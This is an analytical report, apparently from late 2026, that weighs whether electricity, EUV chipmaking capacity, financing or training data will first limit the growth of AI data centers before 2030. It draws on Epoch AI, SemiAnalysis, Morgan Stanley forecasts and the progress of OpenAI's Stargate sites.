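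Whether a delay lasts months or years depends largely on which machines a developer buys. Pandey and colleagues put the wait for turbines derived from jet engines at 18 to 36 months, plus a few weeks to install them. A developer that orders them at the start of a two-year construction project would wait at most about a year for power after the building was ready. Large combined-cycle plants, which burn gas most efficiently, take four to six years, so the same developer would wait two to four years. Epoch AI's estimate of "months" therefore depends on developers choosing faster equipment, usually at a higher price, and on there being enough of it. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, but they expect on-site power to supply only about 3 GW of IT capacity by the end of 2026.

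Some of the sources of supply in Epoch AI's sum also overlap. Gas engines that a data center installs so it can leave the grid at peak times, for example, could count as both gas capacity and demand response. Other customers need new power too. Forecasts that the Duke researchers cite attribute at most 44% of the growth in US electricity demand through 2028 to data centers.

A rough correction for these problems still leaves enough power. If AI gets 44% of the gas and solar, that provides 53 GW instead of 120 GW. Counting 50 GW from demand response instead of 76 GW brings the total to 103 GW. Not all of the 100 GW needed is new demand, because it includes data centers that are already running. Patel says that more than 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, which would be about 20 GW of the 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025. The country therefore needs about 80 GW more, which leaves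 a margin of around 20 GW. On Epoch AI's figures, the margin would be more than 110 GW.

Much faster growth would use up a margin of that size. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the United States to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, which would take the total past 100 GW well before the end of the decade. Epoch AI doubted estimates as high as 250 GW. Still, the SemiAnalysis team expects data centers to make up for the grid's shortfall with their own generators, so it doesn't conclude that the buildout will stall.

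### Epoch AI's replies

Epoch AI argued that these solutions were not yet universal because the surge in demand was only about three years old, which is very little time for the power industry. But companies had started to adopt them. New frontier data centers were running on gas, and Google had agreed to demand response in Indiana and Tennessee.

It also argued that so many executives complain about power because the difficulties are real and the ways around them are unfamiliar and often expensive, which gives companies good reason to push for cheaper electricity. It held that off-grid generation and demand response avoid much of the need for new transformers and transmission lines, which take years to put in place. Companies could also split the largest training runs between sites if no single location could power them.

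Epoch AI was less sure about demand response, since nobody has tried it at close to 100 GW, while building that much generation has far more precedent. It also noted that spending on new power had been fairly conservative, perhaps because suppliers were unsure the demand would last. It thought the more important question was whether investors would keep paying for AI.

Ostrovsky returned to the question for Epoch AI in July 2026 and concluded that American power production would "probably" keep up with data centers. The reasons were much the same, and Ostrovsky cited xAI, which had brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, as an example of how quickly gas can supply power. Ostrovsky was more guarded about demand response, since data centers would already be doing it if it were easy, and acknowledged that utilities might fall behind and leave the country short of power.

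## The case that chips bind first

If developers can buy electricity in time, something else will limit how fast AI computing grows, and Dylan Patel argued in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that it will be chips. He considered the shortage of power and data centers temporary because people can build both fairly quickly. Chip factories take longer, and he said that by 2028 or 2029 their output will depend on how many machines one Dutch company, ASML, can make. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, earns about 40% of its revenue by selling supply-chain data to hedge funds, so it gains when people worry about shortages. He says most of the firm's clients complain that its forecasts are too high.

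### How an AI chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a stencil of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern or deposit material in it. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes almost all advanced AI processors. A wafer on its 3 nm process (a generation name, not a measurement) goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest details.

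TSMC doesn't publish its 3 nm output. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, guessed 150,000 wafers a month. A gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, takes about 55,000 wafers. If the guess is right, TSMC could supply about 33 GW a year by using every 3 nm wafer for Rubin.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm. In April 2026 Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC would add 3 nm production lines in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. By October TSMC had added another Taiwanese fab to the plan, according to a Chinese transcript of its earnings call. The four fabs should start production between early 2027 and 2028. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, and it expects to more than double its capacity for the next generation, 2 nm, in 2027. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment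 in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in remarks quoted by SemiWiki that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. A fab that TSMC approved today would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Amazon, by contrast, has built data centers in as little as eight months.

Processors also need memory that can supply data fast enough. One stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, 20 to 40 times as much as ordinary memory along the same length of the processor's edge. But a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary memory. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 memory wafers, three times the number of 3 nm wafers it needs. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. They have started again,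 but a new fab takes two years, so Patel expects little extra output before late 2027 or 2028.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. t.media reports that demand for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, is growing by about 80% a year and that TSMC is trying to triple capacity. At that rate, demand would triple in less than two years. But packaging is much simpler than making wafers, and Patel expects packaging capacity to be easier to expand.

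The EUV tools are the hardest part to expand. Each one fires a laser three times at every droplet in a stream of molten tin, making the tin emit EUV light. Mirrors made by the German company Zeiss focus the light on the wafer, and successive layers have to line up to within about 3 nanometers. A tool costs $300 million to $400 million. ASML builds it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and reassembles it, which takes many months.

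ASML (2026) estimated that it could make about 65 standard EUV tools in 2026. It planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110. Both expansions fit inside its existing buildings (StatementDog, 2026, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). In October ASML said that even with both increases it would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Some customers had already expressed interest in ordering tools for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), though they could still change their minds.

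### From EUV tools to gigawatts

Patel works out how many tools it takes to make one gigawatt of Rubin chips in a year, measured as IT power:

- The 55,000 wafers of 3 nm processors each pass through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes.
- Another 6,000 wafers of 5 nm chips and the 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. (This implies four or five passes for each memory wafer.)
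- A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
- Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 tools, which he rounds to 3.5.

The world had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to make 70 more that year, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to around 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that is enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year. With cooling and other overhead, data centers would need 240 to 260 GW to run a year's output.

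This is an upper limit because it assumes that AI chips get all of the tools that now also make chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and that tools delivered during 2030 run for the whole year. Without the tools delivered in 2030, the figure is about 170 GW.

A simple projection shows why Patel thinks the limit will arrive around 2028 or 2029. He says the industry is now adding 20 to 30 GW a year. If additions start at 25 GW in 2026 and double every year, they reach 100 GW in 2028 and 200 GW in 2029. The tools in service could make enough chips for about 145 GW in 2028 and 175 GW in 2029, so demand would pass the limit in 2029 even if nobody else needed advanced chips.

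SemiAnalysis's own forecasts are lower. It forecasts about 40 GW worldwide for 2028, far below what the tools could supply, and 84 GW in the United States for 2030, which would mean about 120 GW worldwide if the American share stayed near 70%. AI would then need 60% of the world's EUV capacity, so the tools would limit AI only if other products kept more than 40%, or if AI companies wanted more than SemiAnalysis expects. They may well want more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, and OpenAI alone would then use a quarter of the 200 GW.

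The limit moves by different amounts depending on which assumption changes:

| Change to Patel's assumptions | AI chips a year by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 200 GW |
| ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028 | About 215 GW |
| ASML's output grows 30% every year from 2027 to 2030 | About 245 GW |
| The average tool handles 100 wafers an hour | About 265 GW |
| Other products keep half of the tools' time | 100 GW |

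ASML would make about 185 tools in 2030 if its output kept growing 30% a year. That is nearly twice what Patel expected, but it would raise the limit by less than a quarter because most of the tools in use in 2030 will have been made earlier. Faster tools make a bigger difference if ASML can speed up the old ones too. Patel left such improvements out to keep the arithmetic simple, but Nordqvist reports that ASML's sales from service and upgrades already reached €3.29 billion in a single quarter. Newer kinds of memory lower the limit because they need more EUV layers per wafer.

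Counting chips in gigawatts can also be misleading. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimeter of silicon. Patel suggests that with better cooling they could draw two watts, perhaps for only 20% more performance. Companies short of wafers might accept that trade, so a chip shortage could make a power shortage worse by doubling the electricity needed for the same number of wafers.

### Why EUV is harder to replace than a gas turbine

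Only three companies make the large turbines used in the most efficient gas plants. But SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of equipment that generates electricity from gas, including converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells. Solar panels with batteries are another option. Patel thinks each type could provide tens of gigawatts. These alternatives can cost $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with about $1,500 for an efficient gas plant. The difference is $2,800 per H100. Spread over five years, it adds about 6 cents to the chip's hourly cost of $1.40.

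ASML is the only company that sells EUV tools. Its supply chain has more than 10,000 members, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the optics. Their skills are so specialized that new workers can't learn them quickly.

According to Patel, the immediate obstacle is caution rather than money. The 3.5 tools needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs around $50 billion. But chip companies have lived through several booms and busts, so Nvidia orders less than the AI companies ask for, its suppliers plan for less than Nvidia orders, and so on down to ASML and Zeiss. They lose years before they all believe the demand is real.

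This part of his argument has weakened since March. ASML's July plan for 2027 was slightly above his forecast, and its possible output for 2028 was higher than he had expected for 2030. Epoch AI argues that power supply stagnated because nobody needed more, and the same could be true of EUV tools. But ASML's customers have raised their forecasts too, so a larger supply hasn't ended the shortage.

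Dwarkesh Patel suggested going back to 7 nm chips, which fabs can make without EUV. Dylan Patel replied that the loss in performance would be much greater than the difference in arithmetic speed, because large models run across many chips and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. His example was Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which can be about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper generation at running some models. But he said both use the same process generation, so that gap comes from design and networking, not from better lithography. Engineers could bring some, but not all, of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip.

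He conceded that companies might return to 7 nm chips if computing became valuable enough. Those chips can substitute for ones made with EUV, but they need more silicon and electricity to do the same work. A new memory design with vertically stacked cells could also reduce the number of EUV passes, but probably not before the end of the decade.

### What phones and laptops can give up

Ordinary buyers are already paying for the shortage. Memory that used to cost $3 to $4 a gigabyte had roughly tripled in price by March 2026, which added about $100 to the cost of making an iPhone. Patel expected prices to double again and smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, with sales of cheap phones falling most. In October TSMC said that higher component prices were still hurting consumer markets.

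AI companies are also competing for wafers. When Google asked TSMC for more 2026 capacity, TSMC could offer only 5–10% extra, according to Patel. He says Google has had to fill data centers with Nvidia's chips because it can't get enough of its own. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* that TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity was still short in September. Nvidia and Apple had most of it, though Amazon had secured more 3 nm wafers for its own chips.

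These examples also suggest that AI companies could get more chips without waiting for new fabs by outbidding phone makers, which would weaken the chip-first view. Patel replies that most of the shift in production from consumer devices to AI has already happened. Phones and PCs used to take most of the industry's output, but Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker.

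TSMC's accounts support him on processors. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of its revenue and smartphones 21%. If TSMC could switch all its smartphone production to high-performance chips, revenue from those chips would rise by about 31%, but only once. That revenue grew 22% in the third quarter alone.

AI companies can still take memory from consumer devices, which account for more than half of demand. But high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the 80 gigabytes in one H100 displace 240 to 320 gigabytes, as much as 20 to 27 iPhones contain. The cheap phones that people stop buying contain less memory than iPhones, so each H100 displaces more of them. Even if consumer devices used no memory, the supply for everyone else would only slightly more than double. Reallocation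 can help AI companies for the next year or two, but it can't support repeated doublings.

TSMC would lose money on fabs if its customers lacked the electricity to run the chips, so it sent teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centers. Wei said in October that the feedback was good and that cloud companies were well prepared. He was reassuring investors at the time, but TSMC is spending its own money based on that judgment.

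### China has power but lacks chips

China has plenty of electricity but a shortage of chips. It added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Solar made up about 280 GW of the Chinese total and wind about 80 GW. At the percentages PJM uses to count solar and wind capacity toward peak demand, they would count as only about 64 GW, which is still more than the undiscounted US total.

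Export controls bar China from buying EUV tools, so its fabs make 7 nm chips with ASML's older lithography machines. Patel expects China to have working EUV tools of its own by 2030, but not to be making many. ASML took years to get from a working EUV tool to mass production.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 system has 72. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system did about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's but drew about four times the power, so it used roughly 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

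China can supply the extra electricity its less efficient chips need more easily than it can make the extra chips. Matching the computing speed of one Nvidia chip takes about three of Huawei's, and China has trouble making enough advanced chips, even though it has cheap power to run them.

Chips could limit China while electricity limits the United States, because American companies can buy processors that China can't. China's chip shortage therefore doesn't show that the United States will run out of chips before power. The shortage is also largely political, since export controls would keep China from buying ASML's EUV tools even if ASML doubled its output.

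China's building rate shows that equipment makers and construction crews can add hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, which supports Epoch AI's view that large additions are physically possible. It gives little evidence of whether American developers can get the permits, grid connections and local consent to do the same.

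## The case that money or data binds first

Epoch AI thinks American developers can get the electricity they need, and that whether investors will keep paying is the more important question. Patel's upper limit is 200 GW of AI chips a year by 2030. At his price of $50 billion per gigawatt, building the data centers for those chips would cost about $10 trillion a year, around a third of American GDP. If investors won't provide anything close to that, money will also limit scaling before EUV tools do.

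### The bill for a gigawatt

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a data center with 1 GW of server power costs about $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes to IT hardware and $14 billion to everything else. The research firm Bernstein worked out what share of the total each kind of equipment takes, and *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives some of its percentages. Applying them to Epoch AI's total produces a rough bill:

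| Part of the data center | Cost for 1 GW |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30 billion |
| Generators and turbines | $2.6 billion |
| Transformers | $2.2 billion |
| Backup power supplies | $1.8 billion |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion |
| Building, land, labor and the rest | $5.6 billion |
| Total | $44 billion |

The cost of equipment per gigawatt is rising. If Nvidia now sells $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt, as Huang says, the total cost per gigawatt is closer to $54 billion.

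To turn a purchase price into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies it by a factor that spreads it over the equipment's life and includes a return for investors. The factor is higher for servers because they wear out or become outdated sooner:

**yearly cost = 0.24 × IT hardware + 0.13 × facility + electricity and other running costs**

For the $44 billion site, the first two terms come to $9 billion, and electricity adds about $0.6 billion. Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion is lower because its model has lower capital costs. That estimate rises to $13 billion if the chips stay useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if they stay useful for seven.

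### What would repay 100 GW

The 100 GW that the United States might need by 2030 is facility power. At the typical ratio of 1.3, it would supply about 77 GW of IT power. From there:

- At $44 billion per gigawatt, construction and equipment cost $3.4 trillion.
- At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, the owners need about $650 billion a year to cover their costs and repay investors.
- If the chips last only three years, they need $1 trillion a year.

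Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on all cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). At that rate, the whole cloud market earns about $670 billion a year, which is roughly what American AI data centers alone would have to earn. The AI companies that rent them would have to collect even more from their customers, because they also pay researchers and sales staff.

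OpenAI and Anthropic are still far from that. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported. OpenAI's was $10 billion, about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Together they were earning about $108 billion a year. (The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.)

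Reaching $650 billion by 2030 would take growth of about 57% a year, and reaching $1 trillion would take about 75%. Their combined revenue grew about fivefold in the past year, so growth could slow a lot and still be enough. Their revenue also doesn't have to cover every data center, because Google and Meta can pay for some of their own with advertising revenue. But Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it said price cuts and discounts had cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. Lower prices may attract more customers, but they also reduce the revenue from each unit of computing.

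The companies' losses are a more immediate problem. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue. The loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, though revenue grew faster. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. That loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

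### What the largest companies already spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

Reaching 100 GW doesn't require spending to keep doubling. The 80 GW that the United States still had to build at the end of 2025 would cost about $2.7 trillion, and the four companies would spend $3.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030 if they kept spending at their 2026 rate. Some of the $3.7 trillion will go to warehouses, foreign data centers and replacements for old chips. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter.

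SemiAnalysis forecasts 84 GW of new American data centers in 2030 alone, which would be much harder to finance. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, they would cost at least $2.5 trillion, more than three times what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Money is therefore much more likely to limit AI scaling under the fastest forecasts than under Epoch AI's.

### Where the money comes from

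Until recently, the four largest companies could pay for data centers out of their profits. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, at $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion the year before. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

The four have borrowed around $500 billion since 2024, and investors are demanding higher returns to lend to them, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Smaller builders face much worse terms. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, issued bonds in June that yielded 9.675% at first and about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The rise doesn't change the interest CoreWeave pays on those bonds, but new loans would probably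 cost it more. CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. If it had to refinance all of it, every extra percentage point of interest would eventually add about $360 million a year.

Leases let a company use a data center without paying for it up front. Meta is funding 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the sites once they open in 2028 and 2029. Google has $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that haven't started yet, on top of $924 billion in promised purchases. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is around 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Such promises help builders borrow only if lenders believe the tenant will be able to pay.

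Nvidia has partly answered that concern for OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with the developer, SB Energy, for a first phase of 4.25 GW of IT power. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that Nvidia guaranteed the value of the buildings, up to $105 billion, but not the rent. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must try to find another tenant at the same price, then try to sell the site. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to pay it back. In return, Nvidia gets a stake in SB Energy and becomes the only chip supplier for the first half of the campus.

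The guarantee suggests that lenders wanted more than OpenAI's promise to pay. It also ties Nvidia's finances to its customers' success. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier version that would have included $350 billion in financing for chips. Critics called that version circular. The final deal is smaller but keeps some of the same risk. If demand for AI collapsed, OpenAI would be more likely to default just as the buildings lost value and Nvidia sold fewer chips.

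Companies can also raise money by selling shares, but big tech companies' share prices moved in different directions in late 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion, almost 13% of its value, in one day in October, and Amazon fell about 7% after its results (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Concern about AI spending explains only part of Alphabet's fall, because investors were also worried about slower growth in Google's search business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% the same week.

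Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion by going public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day of trading, even though US stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The closing price implies an offer price of about $83, higher than the $70 to $78 the company had estimated days earlier in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors were still willing to finance a leading AI company while they were selling other shares.

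### How a power delay becomes a shortage of money

A data center earns nothing until it has power, but its owner owes interest from the day it borrows. Suppose a developer borrows the full $44 billion for a 1 GW site at CoreWeave's June rate of 9.675%. If the chips are already installed and the grid connection arrives six months late, the interest for those months is $2.1 billion, or $3.3 billion at a 15% rate. The developer also loses $5 billion to $6 billion in rent. In a normal year it might have only $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion left after covering its costs, so the interest alone could use up a year's surplus.

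A developer that learns of the delay early can postpone its chip order. Then only the $14 billion for the building and its equipment sits idle, and six months of interest on that amount at 9.675% costs about $0.7 billion. Partly for this reason, large cloud companies usually buy servers only months before they need them. Still, AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets that aren't yet in use, according to the Chinese site Wallstreetcn's summary of a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant. Much of that is ordinary construction in progress.

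Contracts determine who bears the loss from a delay. Bryant reports that Anthropic can cancel a $44.6 billion computing contract with the London startup Nscale, without liability, if Nscale delivers late. Oracle would still owe some payments to the backers of a delayed site in New Mexico even if it could defer the rent. Lenders have little evidence for judging these risks, because companies new to data centers are leading nearly half of the American capacity under construction.

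When a delayed grid connection makes one site open late, lenders may charge more for the developer's next site or refuse to finance it. The developer then says it can't raise money, although the grid delay caused the problem. Conversely, a developer that can't borrow may be unable to pay the deposit on its turbines, lose its place in the queue and end up waiting for power.

Spending figures don't separate a shortage of capital from a shortage of physical capacity either. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capex by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity to it. The lower total alone could be mistaken for less willingness to invest. Nvidia lists shortages of land, power, buildings and capital together as risks to its future results.

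What limits scaling may differ by company. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it went public. Yet *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. A company with that much money would hardly pay extra if it could get enough cheaper capacity in time. So Anthropic was short of working data centers rather than money, while CoreWeave may be running into the limits of its credit.

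### Whether money follows demand

People who doubt that money will bind first argue that customers already want more computing than anyone can supply. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply," and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had grown 48%. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. If a new data center fills up as soon as it opens, its owner can show lenders a paying tenant and should be able to finance the next one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "we can fund this plan."

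The potential market is also large. In 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast calculated that $1,000-a-month AI subscriptions for the world's 27 million software engineers would bring in $324 billion a year. That is half of the $650 billion that 100 GW would need, from one profession. AI could be worth that much if it doubled those engineers' productivity, but competition may stop AI companies from charging that price.

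Some of the demand depends on investors, which weakens this argument. OpenAI's costs are about twice its revenue, so investors are in effect paying for much of the computing it rents. A cloud company counts those payments as revenue and uses them to justify building more. If OpenAI couldn't raise money, part of the demand that now exceeds supply would disappear. In November it was raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and had put off going public until 2027.

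The evidence from late 2026 fits a shortage of money for weaker borrowers better than a general shortage. When a weak developer can't finance a site, a richer company can buy the chips or take over the land, so total computing falls by less than the canceled project would have added. A general loss of confidence could also constrain the richest companies, since they now borrow too, and it could happen much faster than a shortage of power or chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI's growth might depart from its current trend.

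### Why few people now expect data to run out first

Language models learn mostly from human-written text, and AI companies have been enlarging their training sets much faster than people write new text. *AI in 2030* estimates that these sets have recently grown 2.7-fold a year and that human-written text might run out by 2030.

The need for data grows more slowly than computation, however. Developers usually get the most from a larger training run by increasing model size and data by about the same factor, so the data needed grows roughly with the square root of the computation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. A run with 5,000 times as much computation, the size Epoch AI considered for 2030, would need about 70 times as much data, or about 1 quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI puts the supply between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, so data would limit the run only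 if the supply turned out to be near the bottom of that range.

Reinforcement learning has since made human text less important. A model tries to solve a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training on these attempts makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written or rewritten. Both methods use computation in place of more human writing, so a shortage of data becomes partly a shortage of chips and electricity.

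This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A business plan is harder to grade automatically, and *AI in 2030* predicts that specialist data for valuable problems will become worth more. A lack of such data could slow progress on particular skills while total computing kept growing. The report still predicts that synthetic data, images and video will provide enough data for the largest training runs of 2030.

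### The minimum time for a training step

Training also has a speed limit that more chips can't remove. A model learns in steps, processing a batch of data and updating itself before the next step begins. The data has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results, so each step takes some minimum time. If that minimum were one second, a 100-day run would have at most 8.64 million steps and would need to process about 116 million tokens in each to get through 1 quadrillion. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch teaches the model very little. Developers can train for longer or redesign the model and network to shorten each step. Even without a major change of that kind, Epoch AI estimates that the limit is 15 to 500 times the size of the run it thought feasible by 2030.

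## Which shortage the evidence of 2026 shows

Data and the minimum time a training step takes probably won't stop AI from scaling before 2030, which leaves power, chips and money as the possible limits. A shortage of each should produce different signs.

If power is the limit, chips arrive before their owners can run them. Some go into storage, buyers postpone their next orders, and anyone with a powered building can charge a high rent for it. If chips are the limit, finished data halls with electricity stand empty while developers wait for servers, and the prices of chips and memory rise. If money is the limit, developers cancel projects that had both chips and power.

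Some of these symptoms are ambiguous. The rent for a working chip rises in either a power shortage or a chip shortage, because a customer needs both the chip and the electricity. Buyers could postpone chip orders because they lack power or because they lack money. Separate prices for powered halls without chips and for chips without a hall would be more useful evidence. In a power shortage, the empty halls would be expensive and chips without a hall would sell at a discount. In a chip shortage, the reverse would be true.

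### Morgan Stanley's 32 GW gap

The most quoted evidence for a power shortage is a Morgan Stanley forecast from the autumn of 2026. The bank expects US data centers to be 32 GW short of power over 2026 to 2028, or 34% of what they need (李, *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险*). These figures imply a need of about 94 GW and an expected supply of about 62 GW. The need is the power required to run the chips that the bank expects companies to sell in those years (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*).

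That supply already includes a lot of power that developers will generate for themselves. The bank counts about 19 GW of gas turbines and engines at data centers and about 6 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, along with some nuclear power and converted cryptocurrency mines. Without the turbines, engines and fuel cells, the gap would be 57 GW. To close the remaining gap with their own generators, developers would have to build more than the bank already expects.

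Other Morgan Stanley figures in circulation include 47, 70 and 77 GW. They probably differ in their end dates and in how much on-site supply the bank subtracted, both of which greatly affect the estimate. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* reports that the gap could widen to about 72 GW by 2029, more than double the 2028 figure.

A forecast shortfall is planned demand minus expected supply. Chips that need 94 GW cannot run on 62 GW, so either the plans or the supply must change before 2028. Buyers may find more power, send chips abroad or order fewer of them. If they order fewer, the shortfall would have reflected inflated plans. Because the shortfall is the difference between two large estimates, small errors in them can change it substantially. If demand is 10% lower than the bank estimates and supply is 10% higher, the shortfall drops from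 32 GW to about 16 GW.

Morgan Stanley's estimate starts from chip sales, which avoids counting the same data center more than once. Adding up requests for power can do this, because a developer may ask several utilities for power and build only one data center. But a forecast of chip sales can also be too high. The bank did not expect the shortage to materially affect its 2027 forecasts for Nvidia and Broadcom, whose managers had already allowed for scarce land, power and buildings. It thought orders for memory, optical parts and power-management chips would fall first, as customers used up the parts they had in stock before buying more. If that is right, most of the damage to chip sales will come after 2027 or fall on smaller suppliers.

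By November the bank was also making a much milder forecast. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* reports that the bank expected about 5 GW of US capacity planned for 2028 to open in 2029, while the big cloud companies broadly kept their spending plans. A one-year delay to 5 GW is equivalent to delaying all 62 GW by about a month. The two forecasts can both be true, because one is about when planned data centers will open and the other is about whether developers can get enough electricity. The bank doesn't seem to believe that a third of American data centers are about to be late, though the 32 GW figure is sometimes read that way.

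### What is holding up OpenAI's sites

Individual projects are better evidence than forecasts, since it's often possible to find out why they are late. The best documented are the sites of Stargate, the $500 billion program in which OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank are building data centers for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) described seven US sites in April, with over 9 GW of planned facility power. This is how they stood by late 2026:

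| Site | Planned size | Latest known state | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | All eight buildings probably running | Fitting out the buildings |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Under construction | Permit for gas engines, granted in November |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction | Permits, mainly for a gas pipeline |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Two buildings structurally complete | Permit for a transmission line |
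| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | First delivery due by the end of 2026 | Local opposition, but reportedly has power and permits |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Not operating in early October | No cause reported |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Little construction visible in April | Town has banned future data centers |

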